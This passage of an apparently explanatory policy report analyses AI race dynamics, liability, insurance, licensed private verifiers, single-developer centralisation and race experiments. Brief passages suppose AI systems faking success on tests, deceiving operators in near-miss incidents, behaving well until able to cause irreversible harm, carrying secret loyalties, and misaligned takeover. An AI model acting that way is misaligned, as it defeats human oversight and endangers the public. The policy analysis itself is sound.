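|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Probability of the shared loss | 14% | 99% |
| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |
| Expected share of income that survives | 86% | 2% |

Both columns have the same agents and technology. Useful work is worth doing only if agents expect little diversion, because they then expect profits to survive. Firms that would rather pace themselves can get stuck in a race in much the same way.

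Nobody has measured how close real firms are to the second column. Pinter collected twelve assessments of plausible values from four language models. The central values in all twelve led to a single outcome, with agents diverting between 1 and 6.6 per cent of capacity and at most a 1.3 per cent probability of the shared loss. These are chatbots' guesses about a hypothetical software industry, and a more pessimistic combination of values from within one response's ranges restored the second outcome. The restraint also depends on agents valuing profit, because prices would not restrain an agent that valued only its score.

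In an extension of the model, owners can pay for better verification, for example with hidden tests that make success harder to fake. A firm that does this gets more useful work from its agent. But when all firms do it, production grows and they compete for the same workers, so wages rise. This makes useful AI work less profitable and partly undoes the improvement. Without shared risk, firms would already be spending slightly too much on verification. With shared risk, more verification also makes the loss less likely, but this may or may not outweigh the effect on wages. A small coordinated shift of spending from new AI capacity to verification does raise welfare. The safety mandate in Gan's model had a similar weakness, because developers responded by speeding up. In both models, requiring more safety work achieves more when something also limits the growth of capability or capacity.

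### Liability beyond a company's assets

Fees and prices reflect only the harm that somebody in the market has to pay for. A developer and its customers can settle by contract who bears a loss, but other people injured by the system have no contract with either. Liability law can add the harm to these outsiders to the price. The Institute for Law & AI, in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), argues that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know best which ones are worth the money.

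Current American law gives limited help to third parties harmed by AI. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that a developer is generally liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that the precaution would have prevented the harm. Few precautions are well established for the newest AI systems.

Even under a stricter law, a company could not pay more than it owns. Suppose that releasing a model early adds a 1 per cent chance of $20 trillion in harm. The expected cost to society is $200 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion faces an expected cost of only $10 billion. It would release the model for an expected gain of $15 billion, and it would refuse to spend $30 billion on a precaution that eliminated the danger.

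Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court awards. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell showed that under this rule a judgment-proof company takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity.

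A negligence rule, under which a company that took reasonable care pays nothing, can work better than strict liability. Suppose a precaution costs $6 billion and halves the danger. Under strict liability, it reduces the company's expected damages by only $5 billion, from $10 billion, so the company doesn't buy it. Under negligence, if courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, buying it saves the company the full $10 billion. This advantage disappears if the precaution costs more than $10 billion, and it depends on courts knowing which precautions to require.

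Shavell also pointed out that judgment-proof companies have little reason to insure themselves. At a fair price, full cover for the early release would cost $200 billion but protect the company from an expected loss of only $10 billion.

Some proposals would increase the amount of money that courts could reach. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues for tying each AI company's financial fate to its rivals', so that they have a reason to monitor one another and share alignment technology. Yet three companies worth $1 trillion each would together face only $30 billion of the $200 billion.

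Trout (2024) would instead charge for the risk in advance. Developers above a threshold of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on the danger it poses. The company in the example could pay $200 billion before a catastrophe, even though it could never pay $20 trillion afterward. The fee is difficult to set. Trout recommends tying it to computing power, which is relatively easy to measure, but a fee based only on computing power would reward smaller training runs rather than more careful ones.

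### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another way to collect the missing money before a catastrophe. A catastrophe may follow smaller incidents, such as one in which an AI system deceives its operators and injures a few people when it might have injured millions. Weil wants courts to add punitive damages in such cases to reflect the much greater harm the developer risked. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop.

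In the example, a court cannot make the company pay for $190 billion of the expected harm. If releasing the model early also carries a 20 per cent chance of a near miss, punitive damages of $950 billion would cover this amount, because 20 per cent of $950 billion is $190 billion. The company could just about pay that. If the chance of a near miss is only 10 per cent, the damages would have to be $1.9 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. For a catastrophe with probability p and harm H, and a company with assets W, the probability of a near miss must be at least p(H/W − 1), or 19 per cent here. Weil's method therefore works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

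A judge or jury would also have to put a probability on a disaster that didn't happen, and experts disagree about such probabilities by large factors. Supporters can fairly reply that insurers and regulators need the same estimate, and that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be lawful. Earlier case law allowed courts to consider the harm that could have occurred, which helps Weil's argument, but nobody has tested it on sums like these.

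Large awards would also give companies a strong motive to hide near misses, so the proposal needs reporting duties and whistleblower protection. The proposal could do nothing about an AI system that behaved well until it was able to cause irreversible damage, because there would be no earlier incident to sue over.

### What insurers can and cannot price

A legislature could forbid developers to train or release powerful models without liability insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to prevent accidents. They could charge careless developers more, make safety measures a condition of cover and inspect their clients, as boiler insurers did in the nineteenth century. However, *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private verification of AI, points out that insurers cannot price a risk until the law establishes who is responsible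 for the harm.

The usual objection to insurance is moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when somebody else will pay. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance's effect on risk-taking depends on how distorted incentives already were, and lists judgment-proofness among the distortions. A company that expects to pay $10 billion of a $200 billion harm already has weak reasons to be careful, so insurance is less likely to make it careless and has more room to make it careful. Insurance can do this only if the insurer can tell careful clients from careless ones, because developers who all paid the same premium would save nothing by adding safety measures.

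Insurers do best with losses that are frequent, limited in size and independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the firms use the same AI model and would all be hit by the same flaw at once, the expected payment is still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1 per cent chance of having to pay $10 billion.

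According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, generative AI fails several of insurers' standard tests of insurability. The largest possible loss is too big, partly because so many firms rely on the same few models. Insurers also cannot see how their clients use AI or whether those clients have the safeguards they describe. Past claims are a poor guide to the size of future ones, since they range from 812 Canadian dollars for a false statement by an airline's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

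Many insurers are therefore preparing to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 of them filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that American state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April. W. R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Most older business policies still cover AI because they don't mention it, and insurers with approval to exclude it don't have to do so. AIG obtained approval but said it had no plans to use the exclusion. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but generally for no more than $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover, a tiny fraction of the $20 trillion in the example.

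Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more optimistic about pricing, though Trout works for an AI insurance start-up and so has an interest in the conclusion. Every new technology lacks loss records, and insurers can test AI systems by attacking them, which is much cheaper than testing a reactor. Trout notes that nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per roughly 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be about right, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. Even a crude premium based on a developer's size and activity would restrain the industry as a whole by making expansion more expensive, but it wouldn't reward the more careful developers.

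Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that leads companies to reduce the danger. Trout partly agrees. Insurers pay for lawsuits rather than for harm itself, so a good lawyer may save them more money than a good safety measure. After some cyberattacks, insurers' lawyers have kept investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and imposing liability without proof of fault for certain catastrophes, which would leave lawyers less to dispute.

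That still leaves the problem of finding enough capital. A law requiring cover that nobody sells would in effect ban the activity. Trout suggests a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies own together. They would have reason to watch each other, and no single company would control the board. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, and requiring developers to issue them could be a condition of a licence. Investors place money in a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose the money if a defined disaster occurs. Both would increase the capital available to cover losses, but neither could plausibly raise it to $20 trillion.

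CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. This would help victims, but unless the government charged developers for the protection, the public would again bear the cost of the worst outcomes. Compulsory insurance could help considerably with harms in the billions. For larger harms, it becomes a tax on developers or a subsidy to them, depending on what the government charges for the backstop.

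### Private regulators that developers must hire

Insurance gives a private company a financial reason to supervise developers. Regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark first proposed in 2019, would create companies whose whole business is supervision. In the current version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that write their own standards make choices about public values without answering to the public. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark co-founded and works for Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

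The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, while the government would check their results and suspend or revoke the licences of those that fell short. This competition is meant to draw investment and skilled engineers into new ways of testing and monitoring AI.

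Hadfield and Clark use the example of biological weapons. The government announces a date by which all developers of the most capable models must hire a licensed company to look for dangerous weaknesses by attacking their models. An expert group grants licences to testers whose work gives high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. The group reassesses the testers regularly and tightens or clarifies the standard as knowledge improves.

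They acknowledge that competition among regulators may fail where only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, since each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Frontier AI development is close to this situation. In the case they consider favourable, a government oversees five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. With only a handful of leading developers, there might be as many regulators as developers, and losing one client could ruin a regulator. The scheme seems better suited to the many firms that build products on AI models than to the models' developers.

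American legislators have nevertheless taken up the idea for leading developers, calling the certifiers independent verification organisations. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. A Connecticut law of the same year set up a pilot with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. A full shield would remove even the $10 billion of expected liability in the example, leaving only the certifier to constrain the developer.

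The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fathom supports the bill because it sets one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets competing verifiers improve their methods of meeting it. Illinois has already passed a requirement that large developers be audited starting in 2028, but it does not create a market of licensed regulators.

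### How to pay the inspectors

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that a verifier that wants to keep its clients has a financial reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark also see this danger, and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Their safeguard is that a government can revoke a verifier's licence. This works only if the government notices poor work, and a verifier that is lenient about catastrophic risks could have a perfect record until a disaster happens.

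The essay instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own capital. This is an advantage for moderate harms, but insurers also have limited assets, and one with $50 billion would treat a $20 trillion catastrophe as a $50 billion loss. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would break the financial tie between developers and their assessors more directly. Companies would pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million each for the largest, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors.

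Paying inspectors with public money doesn't guarantee good inspections either. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that can be careful or lax. A careful regulator spends 1 unit more and detects unsafe conduct 60 per cent of the time, while a lax one detects nothing. AI companies see which kind they face before they decide how to behave. The government pays regulators 1.2 units per company in one of two ways. A bounty rewards them only for catching unsafe conduct. A vigilance payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe conduct.

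The table gives a regulator's net payoff in each case, calculated from their formulas.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful | Bounty: lax | Vigilance: careful | Vigilance: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safely only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. A careful regulator deters its clients from misbehaving, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the money it invested. Regulators learn to be lax, and companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty could make careful regulation profitable while companies are reckless, but regulators would stop earning it once companies reformed. With vigilance payments, a careful regulator is paid for deterrence, and a lax one loses its payment when its clients misbehave.

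Even with vigilance payments, regulators may grow complacent and let unsafe conduct return, because when companies always behave safely, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. In the simulations, many regulators invested in careful inspection where society needed it, but not all did. Higher payments would increase the number of careful regulators, but would also slow companies whose work posed little risk.

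The simulations had 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that learned by copying their more successful peers, so they poorly represent an industry with a few giant developers. Bova and colleagues also assume that the government eventually discovers violations that a lax regulator missed. The government can take back a payment only if it finds these violations itself, so it would still need its own inspectors who understand the most advanced models.

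## Arguments for and against backing one developer

The single-winner strategy would end the competition between developers, which insurance, liability and private inspection all leave in place. It did well in Gan's model of the domestic race, but that model left out foreign rivals and any harm the winner might do with its power. How much the strategy could achieve in practice depends on who the developer is, who chose it and what holds its rivals back.

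### Three versions

Investors, engineers, customers and government buyers could each back the private company they judge most careful, based on its safety research, public promises and past conduct. Their support wouldn't stop other companies from developing AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) lists ways a government could remove the competition. The government could subsidise the company, restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips, waive antitrust law so that the company can buy its rivals, or require a licence for AGI projects and issue only one. Officials would then be choosing the winner, and they might use different criteria from the company's supporters.

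A government could also merge the leading developers into one state-led project, with the Manhattan Project as the usual model. The president or the legislature would make that choice, and would probably care about military strength at least as much as about caution. Domestic law could keep other companies out, but the government would have only chip export controls, diplomatic pressure and its own speed to use against foreign rivals.

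Several countries could instead build transformative AI together. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raises the possibility that major governments set up a project that many current efforts would join. The members would not have to choose among existing companies, but they would have to agree on where to locate the project, who would staff it and how to allocate votes. Bostrom discusses two precedents, CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and Intelsat (a consortium that built a global satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use). Intelsat still faced a rival system built by the Soviet Union and other socialist countries.

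Members of a shared AI project would therefore need a binding agreement to give up their national projects and ban private ones. Bostrom doubts that the political will for this exists, and expects that an international staff would make theft hard to prevent. China might still be more willing to close its own projects for a shared one than for an American company. But much of the safety benefit would come from the states' agreement to ban other projects, regardless of who then built the AI.

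### What one project could offer

The main attraction of backing one developer is that it gives that developer more time for safety work. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest domestic rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. It can pause for two months to work on safety before a rival overtakes it. If the domestic rival joins it, it can pause for eight. Pooling the two companies' chips might extend the lead further.

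Backing one developer could also improve security. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend, and probably the help of the state's best security services. Oversight would be simpler too. A government with only twenty people who understand the most advanced models could assign them all to the one developer, which could not seek out a more lenient inspector. However, the inspectors would have no second developer to compare it with.

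These benefits rest on four premises:

- Backers can identify the right developer in advance. They have to judge it while caution is still fairly cheap, and a careless company can copy the outward signs of care. The most careful company may also be too slow to win. Even people who put safety first disagree about whether Anthropic, which presents itself as a careful developer, deserves that reputation.
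- The developer stays careful after it wins. Customers who can leave, rivals who look for its mistakes and employees who can find similar work elsewhere all restrain a company today. They restrain it much less once it has no competitors.
- The developer can keep its lead. Spies, departing staff and published research all help followers, and every month of pausing uses up some of the lead.
- Its special status does not provoke a foreign race. A rival state may see a single national project as a bid for military dominance and respond with its own.

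If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all four holding would be only about 41 per cent. In practice the premises are linked, since a developer that provokes a foreign race will also find it harder to keep its lead. The strategy could still do some good if one premise failed. But its supporters have to defend all four, and they often concentrate on the domestic race.

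### Hadshar and Davidson's assessment

The most systematic comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They examine how racing, information security and power would change if the United States and its allies had one project instead of several.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. A merger would also remove the benefits of competition. Competing companies have reason to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

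The effect on the race with China could go either way. Speeding up early could widen the American lead and leave the United States more time to pause later. But China might merge its own efforts in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might also slow the project. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to defend a pause at the crucial time. If, in the example above, merging brought American transformative AI forward by six months and China's response did the same for China, the lead would still be eight months, but both countries would have done six months less safety research.

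Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be harder to steal from but a more attractive target. Attacks might come earlier and be more serious, and a very large project would have more employees and buildings to protect than several small ones. They think centralisation would do more to keep dangerous models from weaker attackers than from China, which has great resources and would have even more reason to steal them. A government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

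They see power concentration as the greatest harm of backing a single project. The project would have more resources than any single competitor has now, and no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Without competition, it would have little reason to sell its best systems widely or cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can pay much more attention to one project than to five. A small group could then more easily give an AI system secret loyalties, so that it covertly serves them, and use it to seize permanent control.

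Good design could reduce these dangers. For instance, the project might only train and test the underlying models, while many private companies adapted them and sold access. It could also face limits on how it earns money, lobbies or invests in the media. But a powerful project could abandon its safeguards, whereas competitors restrain a company whether or not it agrees. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that seemed close to robust enough to prevent this.

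They conclude that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, because China's reaction could cancel much of the gain in safety and the concentration of power would be extreme and hard to undo. They hold this view tentatively, but warn against being very confident that centralising would be good. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

Their conclusion relies on the belief that governments can feasibly regulate the worst effects of a race between Western companies. Two years later, that looks optimistic, since no American law yet limits how fast the leading developers may advance. The ways they say they could be wrong include weak regulation and a slower Chinese response than they expect.

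### Replies to their case

Each additional project is another chance to build a misaligned system, an idea that also underlies Dewey's calculation. If each project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the total risk is 27 per cent for three projects and 41 per cent for five. A single project would be riskier than the three combined only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe were above 27 per cent, nearly three times that of each of the three.

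The argument holds only if one misaligned system is enough to cause catastrophe, even when other developers have aligned systems that could help contain it. The failures must also be at least partly independent. If all three projects use the same training methods and would fail because of the same flaw, the total risk remains 10 per cent. A single project also takes a new risk with each generation of models it trains. Fewer projects still mean fewer chances of failure at any given time, so the reply has force, but 27 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

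A thief, likewise, needs to steal from only one project. If each of three projects has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 49 per cent, again assuming independence. A single project would be as exposed only if it attracted much more serious attacks. This is a good argument against the claim that several companies could be secure enough, unless the government can bring the weakest of them up to a high standard.

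The disagreement about misalignment risk matters more than either calculation. Suppose that centralising adds 10 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that this would be as bad as an AI takeover. If three independent projects each carry a 10 per cent risk of misalignment, moving to one removes 17 points of that risk, which outweighs the 10 points added. If all three would fail together, moving to one removes nothing. Hadshar and Davidson put the probability of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, so in their view even eliminating that risk would not offset the added risk of dictatorship. Somebody who accepted Gan's baseline of 75 per cent would see far more to gain from centralising.

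Another reply is that power may become concentrated anyway. Once AI automates AI research, the leading company could pull so far ahead that nobody could resist it, without the safeguards that a planned project might include. Some people also argue that rising costs or national security will lead to a single project anyway, so it is better to design a good one early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that early design would be better if centralisation were inevitable, but they don't think it is. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, the market can support two projects. The state can secure its interests through defence contracts. A law could also force the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. That would limit the company's power, but it would also shorten the lead that a careful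 developer could use to work on safety.

### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes open global investment, which would spread ownership of AGI companies without nationalising them. Companies developing AGI would sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Each company's home government would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product, but would promise not to seize the company or impose special taxes on it. Several companies could operate side by side, or a government could license only one. Bostrom takes no position on which is better, so the proposal would affect who owns a winning company more than whether a single company wins.

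Foreign investors, and political elites in particular, might have less reason to race against a company or sabotage it if they shared in its profits. Property law is also older and better tested than any new institution for AI, and shared ownership could start at once because it is close to present practice. Bostrom also argues that global share ownership would be fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans owned an equal share of a national project and nobody else owned any, the worldwide coefficient would be 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership.

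This is a modest advantage, and a share of the profits does not bring an equal share of control. In Bostrom's example, a company has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose these make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of all shares. The top class then holds 85 per cent of the votes, and a country that buys 20 per cent of the company in ordinary shares gets 1.7 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would ideally distribute votes widely too, but founders and the American government would have strong reasons to resist. China would hardly give up its own projects for so little influence, and Bostrom accepts that the prospect of shares is not enough to make rivals stop today.

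A company could make seizure harder by placing data centres in several countries. It could also set its computers to run only while enough foreign governments keep sending a coded signal of approval, but the United States would be unlikely to accept such a veto over a technology with military uses. Bostrom expects the single-developer model to limit power concentration partly because company and government would each hold some power. But if AI advances too fast for ordinary regulation, he thinks oversight may require an unusually close partnership between them, which would weaken that separation.

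### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A company could also voluntarily help a rival win. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

The clause addresses a real problem, because a race that ends in a merger leaves more time for safety than one that runs to the finish. But OpenAI decides whether the other project is careful, whether it is close and what help to give. The clause also covers only a project that is ahead of OpenAI, so it is weakest in a close race, where stepping aside would do the most good. If OpenAI and a rival each expected a 60 per cent chance of success within two years, OpenAI could reasonably say that the rival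 was not going to get there first, and keep competing.

OpenAI has never formally withdrawn the promise. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, and the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that tracked OpenAI's corporate restructuring, lists the clause among the commitments that survived the restructuring. However, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the chief executive's statement of OpenAI's current approach, omits the clause. Altman writes only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That reading goes further than the text, but a promise the company no longer repeats is a poor basis for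 a rival's plans.

The promise has also never been tested. OpenAI has never announced that another project met the condition, and no outside body is responsible for deciding when one does. The two-year window may already matter, because Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in June, in *Built for broad benefit*, that AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If they are right, a rival with similar abilities could be close to meeting the condition, and OpenAI would have to judge whether it had done so while competing with it for customers and staff.

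### The 2026 debate over state control

Altman has also expressed some sympathy for a government project, saying in remarks reported by Futurism in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Altman's later statements favour spreading power. In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. In September, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported, Altman argued that no single country or laboratory should accumulate outsized power. Someone could think a public project would have been better in principle and still oppose one now. OpenAI also has an interest in staying independent.

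Others want the state to take over the AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for nationalising them without compensation under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Ackerman regards advanced AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy owners. Public ownership would remove the owners' private interest in racing. But it would give the government the direct control that Hadshar and Davidson fear, so supporters of nationalisation need to explain who would restrain the government.

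Most proposals are for a public share in the companies. In *Automatic for the people?*, the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan recounts Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal in June that the government take 50 per cent of the big AI companies and hold the shares in a public wealth fund. President Trump responded warmly and spoke of a partnership with the American public. Officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about giving up shares voluntarily. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) writes that OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5 per cent stake, and thinks a limited public stake without control could make the companies more legitimate.

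A large stake in each company could weaken the race, though these plans would not by themselves create a single winner. In the payoff table for companies A and B, their combined payoff is 8 if both take care, 5 if one hurries and 2 if both hurry. An owner who controlled both would therefore have both take care. Owning half of each company might give an owner that much control, but a 5 per cent stake without votes would provide only money.

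Owning a stake in AI companies would also give the government a financial reason to regulate them leniently. If a safety rule reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose $5 billion and a 50 per cent stake $50 billion. A government that wants the public to benefit from AI could avoid much of this conflict by taxing profits across the whole economy, so that its revenue depended less on a few developers.

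Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI companies. Thierer argues that markets discover which products and technical approaches work, that a government with a share in the companies would end up making those choices instead, and that broad taxes and general regulation would deal with the problems better. The argument about discovery is strong against a single national project, which could commit a whole country to one mistaken approach to alignment, but much weaker against a small stake without votes. It also does little to answer the worry about racing, because competition can speed up the discovery of dangerous capabilities as well as good products.

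### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute that began over a contract shows how quickly a government can turn against a developer. The Defense Department started using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025. That September, the department insisted on being able to use it for all lawful purposes, according to an Anthropic court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

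On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed", but said the company had wanted to calm the conflict (Fortune, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash*, 2026).

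The courts have since disagreed about the label, which the department had applied under two laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The judge found it inconsistent to call the company a potential saboteur while discussing the use of its newer Mythos model for sensitive work (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law concerns what a supplier does rather than why (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, though the ruling doesn't bar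 Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and on 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The case counts against the premise that a state would choose the most careful developer and keep supporting it, although it concerns military use rather than alignment and involves a single administration. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's favour because it insisted on limits, which is the kind of behaviour people would want from a careful developer.

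A military has good reason to worry about a supplier that can decide what its tools will do, and many citizens would rather leave such decisions to elected officials than to a company. Because there were several developers, the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic did not need an outright winner. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, and Anthropic could keep its limits and sell to other customers. With only one developer, either the company would have had a veto over the military or the government would have had to force the company to give way.

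## Experiments on races, pledges and sanctions

Much of the case for or against each strategy depends on how people react when a rival hurries, when nobody enforces a promise, or when cheating is punished. Researchers can study these reactions in experiments by changing one rule at a time, which nobody can do with an industry.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up online volunteers and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company 1 step forward and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Each player also earns points for the round, at 50 points to the pound:

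| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who are level split them. The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything he or she has earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, which is fixed for each pair.

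Suppose Anna and Ben play with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, and the game ends after five rounds.

| Round | Anna | Ben | Points (Anna, Ben) | Steps so far (Anna, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 1, 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 2.5, 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.5, 6 |

Ben opens aggressively, Anna responds the same way and catches up, and her last Unsafe move wins her the race by half a step. She earns 8.4 points from the rounds and 100 from the prize, worth about £2.17 in total. Because three of her five moves were Unsafe, she has a 36 per cent chance of losing all of it, so her expected earnings are about 69 points. Ben keeps 6.6 points, worth 13 pence. If both had played Safe throughout, each would have earned 55 points for certain.

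The next table gives the expected points for players who never change their move, calculated with Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas. It also shows how often the real players chose Unsafe from round 2 onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
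| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 60 and 90 per cent, a player does better by matching a rival who always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe. Companies A and B faced this same game of trust when they stood to lose enough from an accident.

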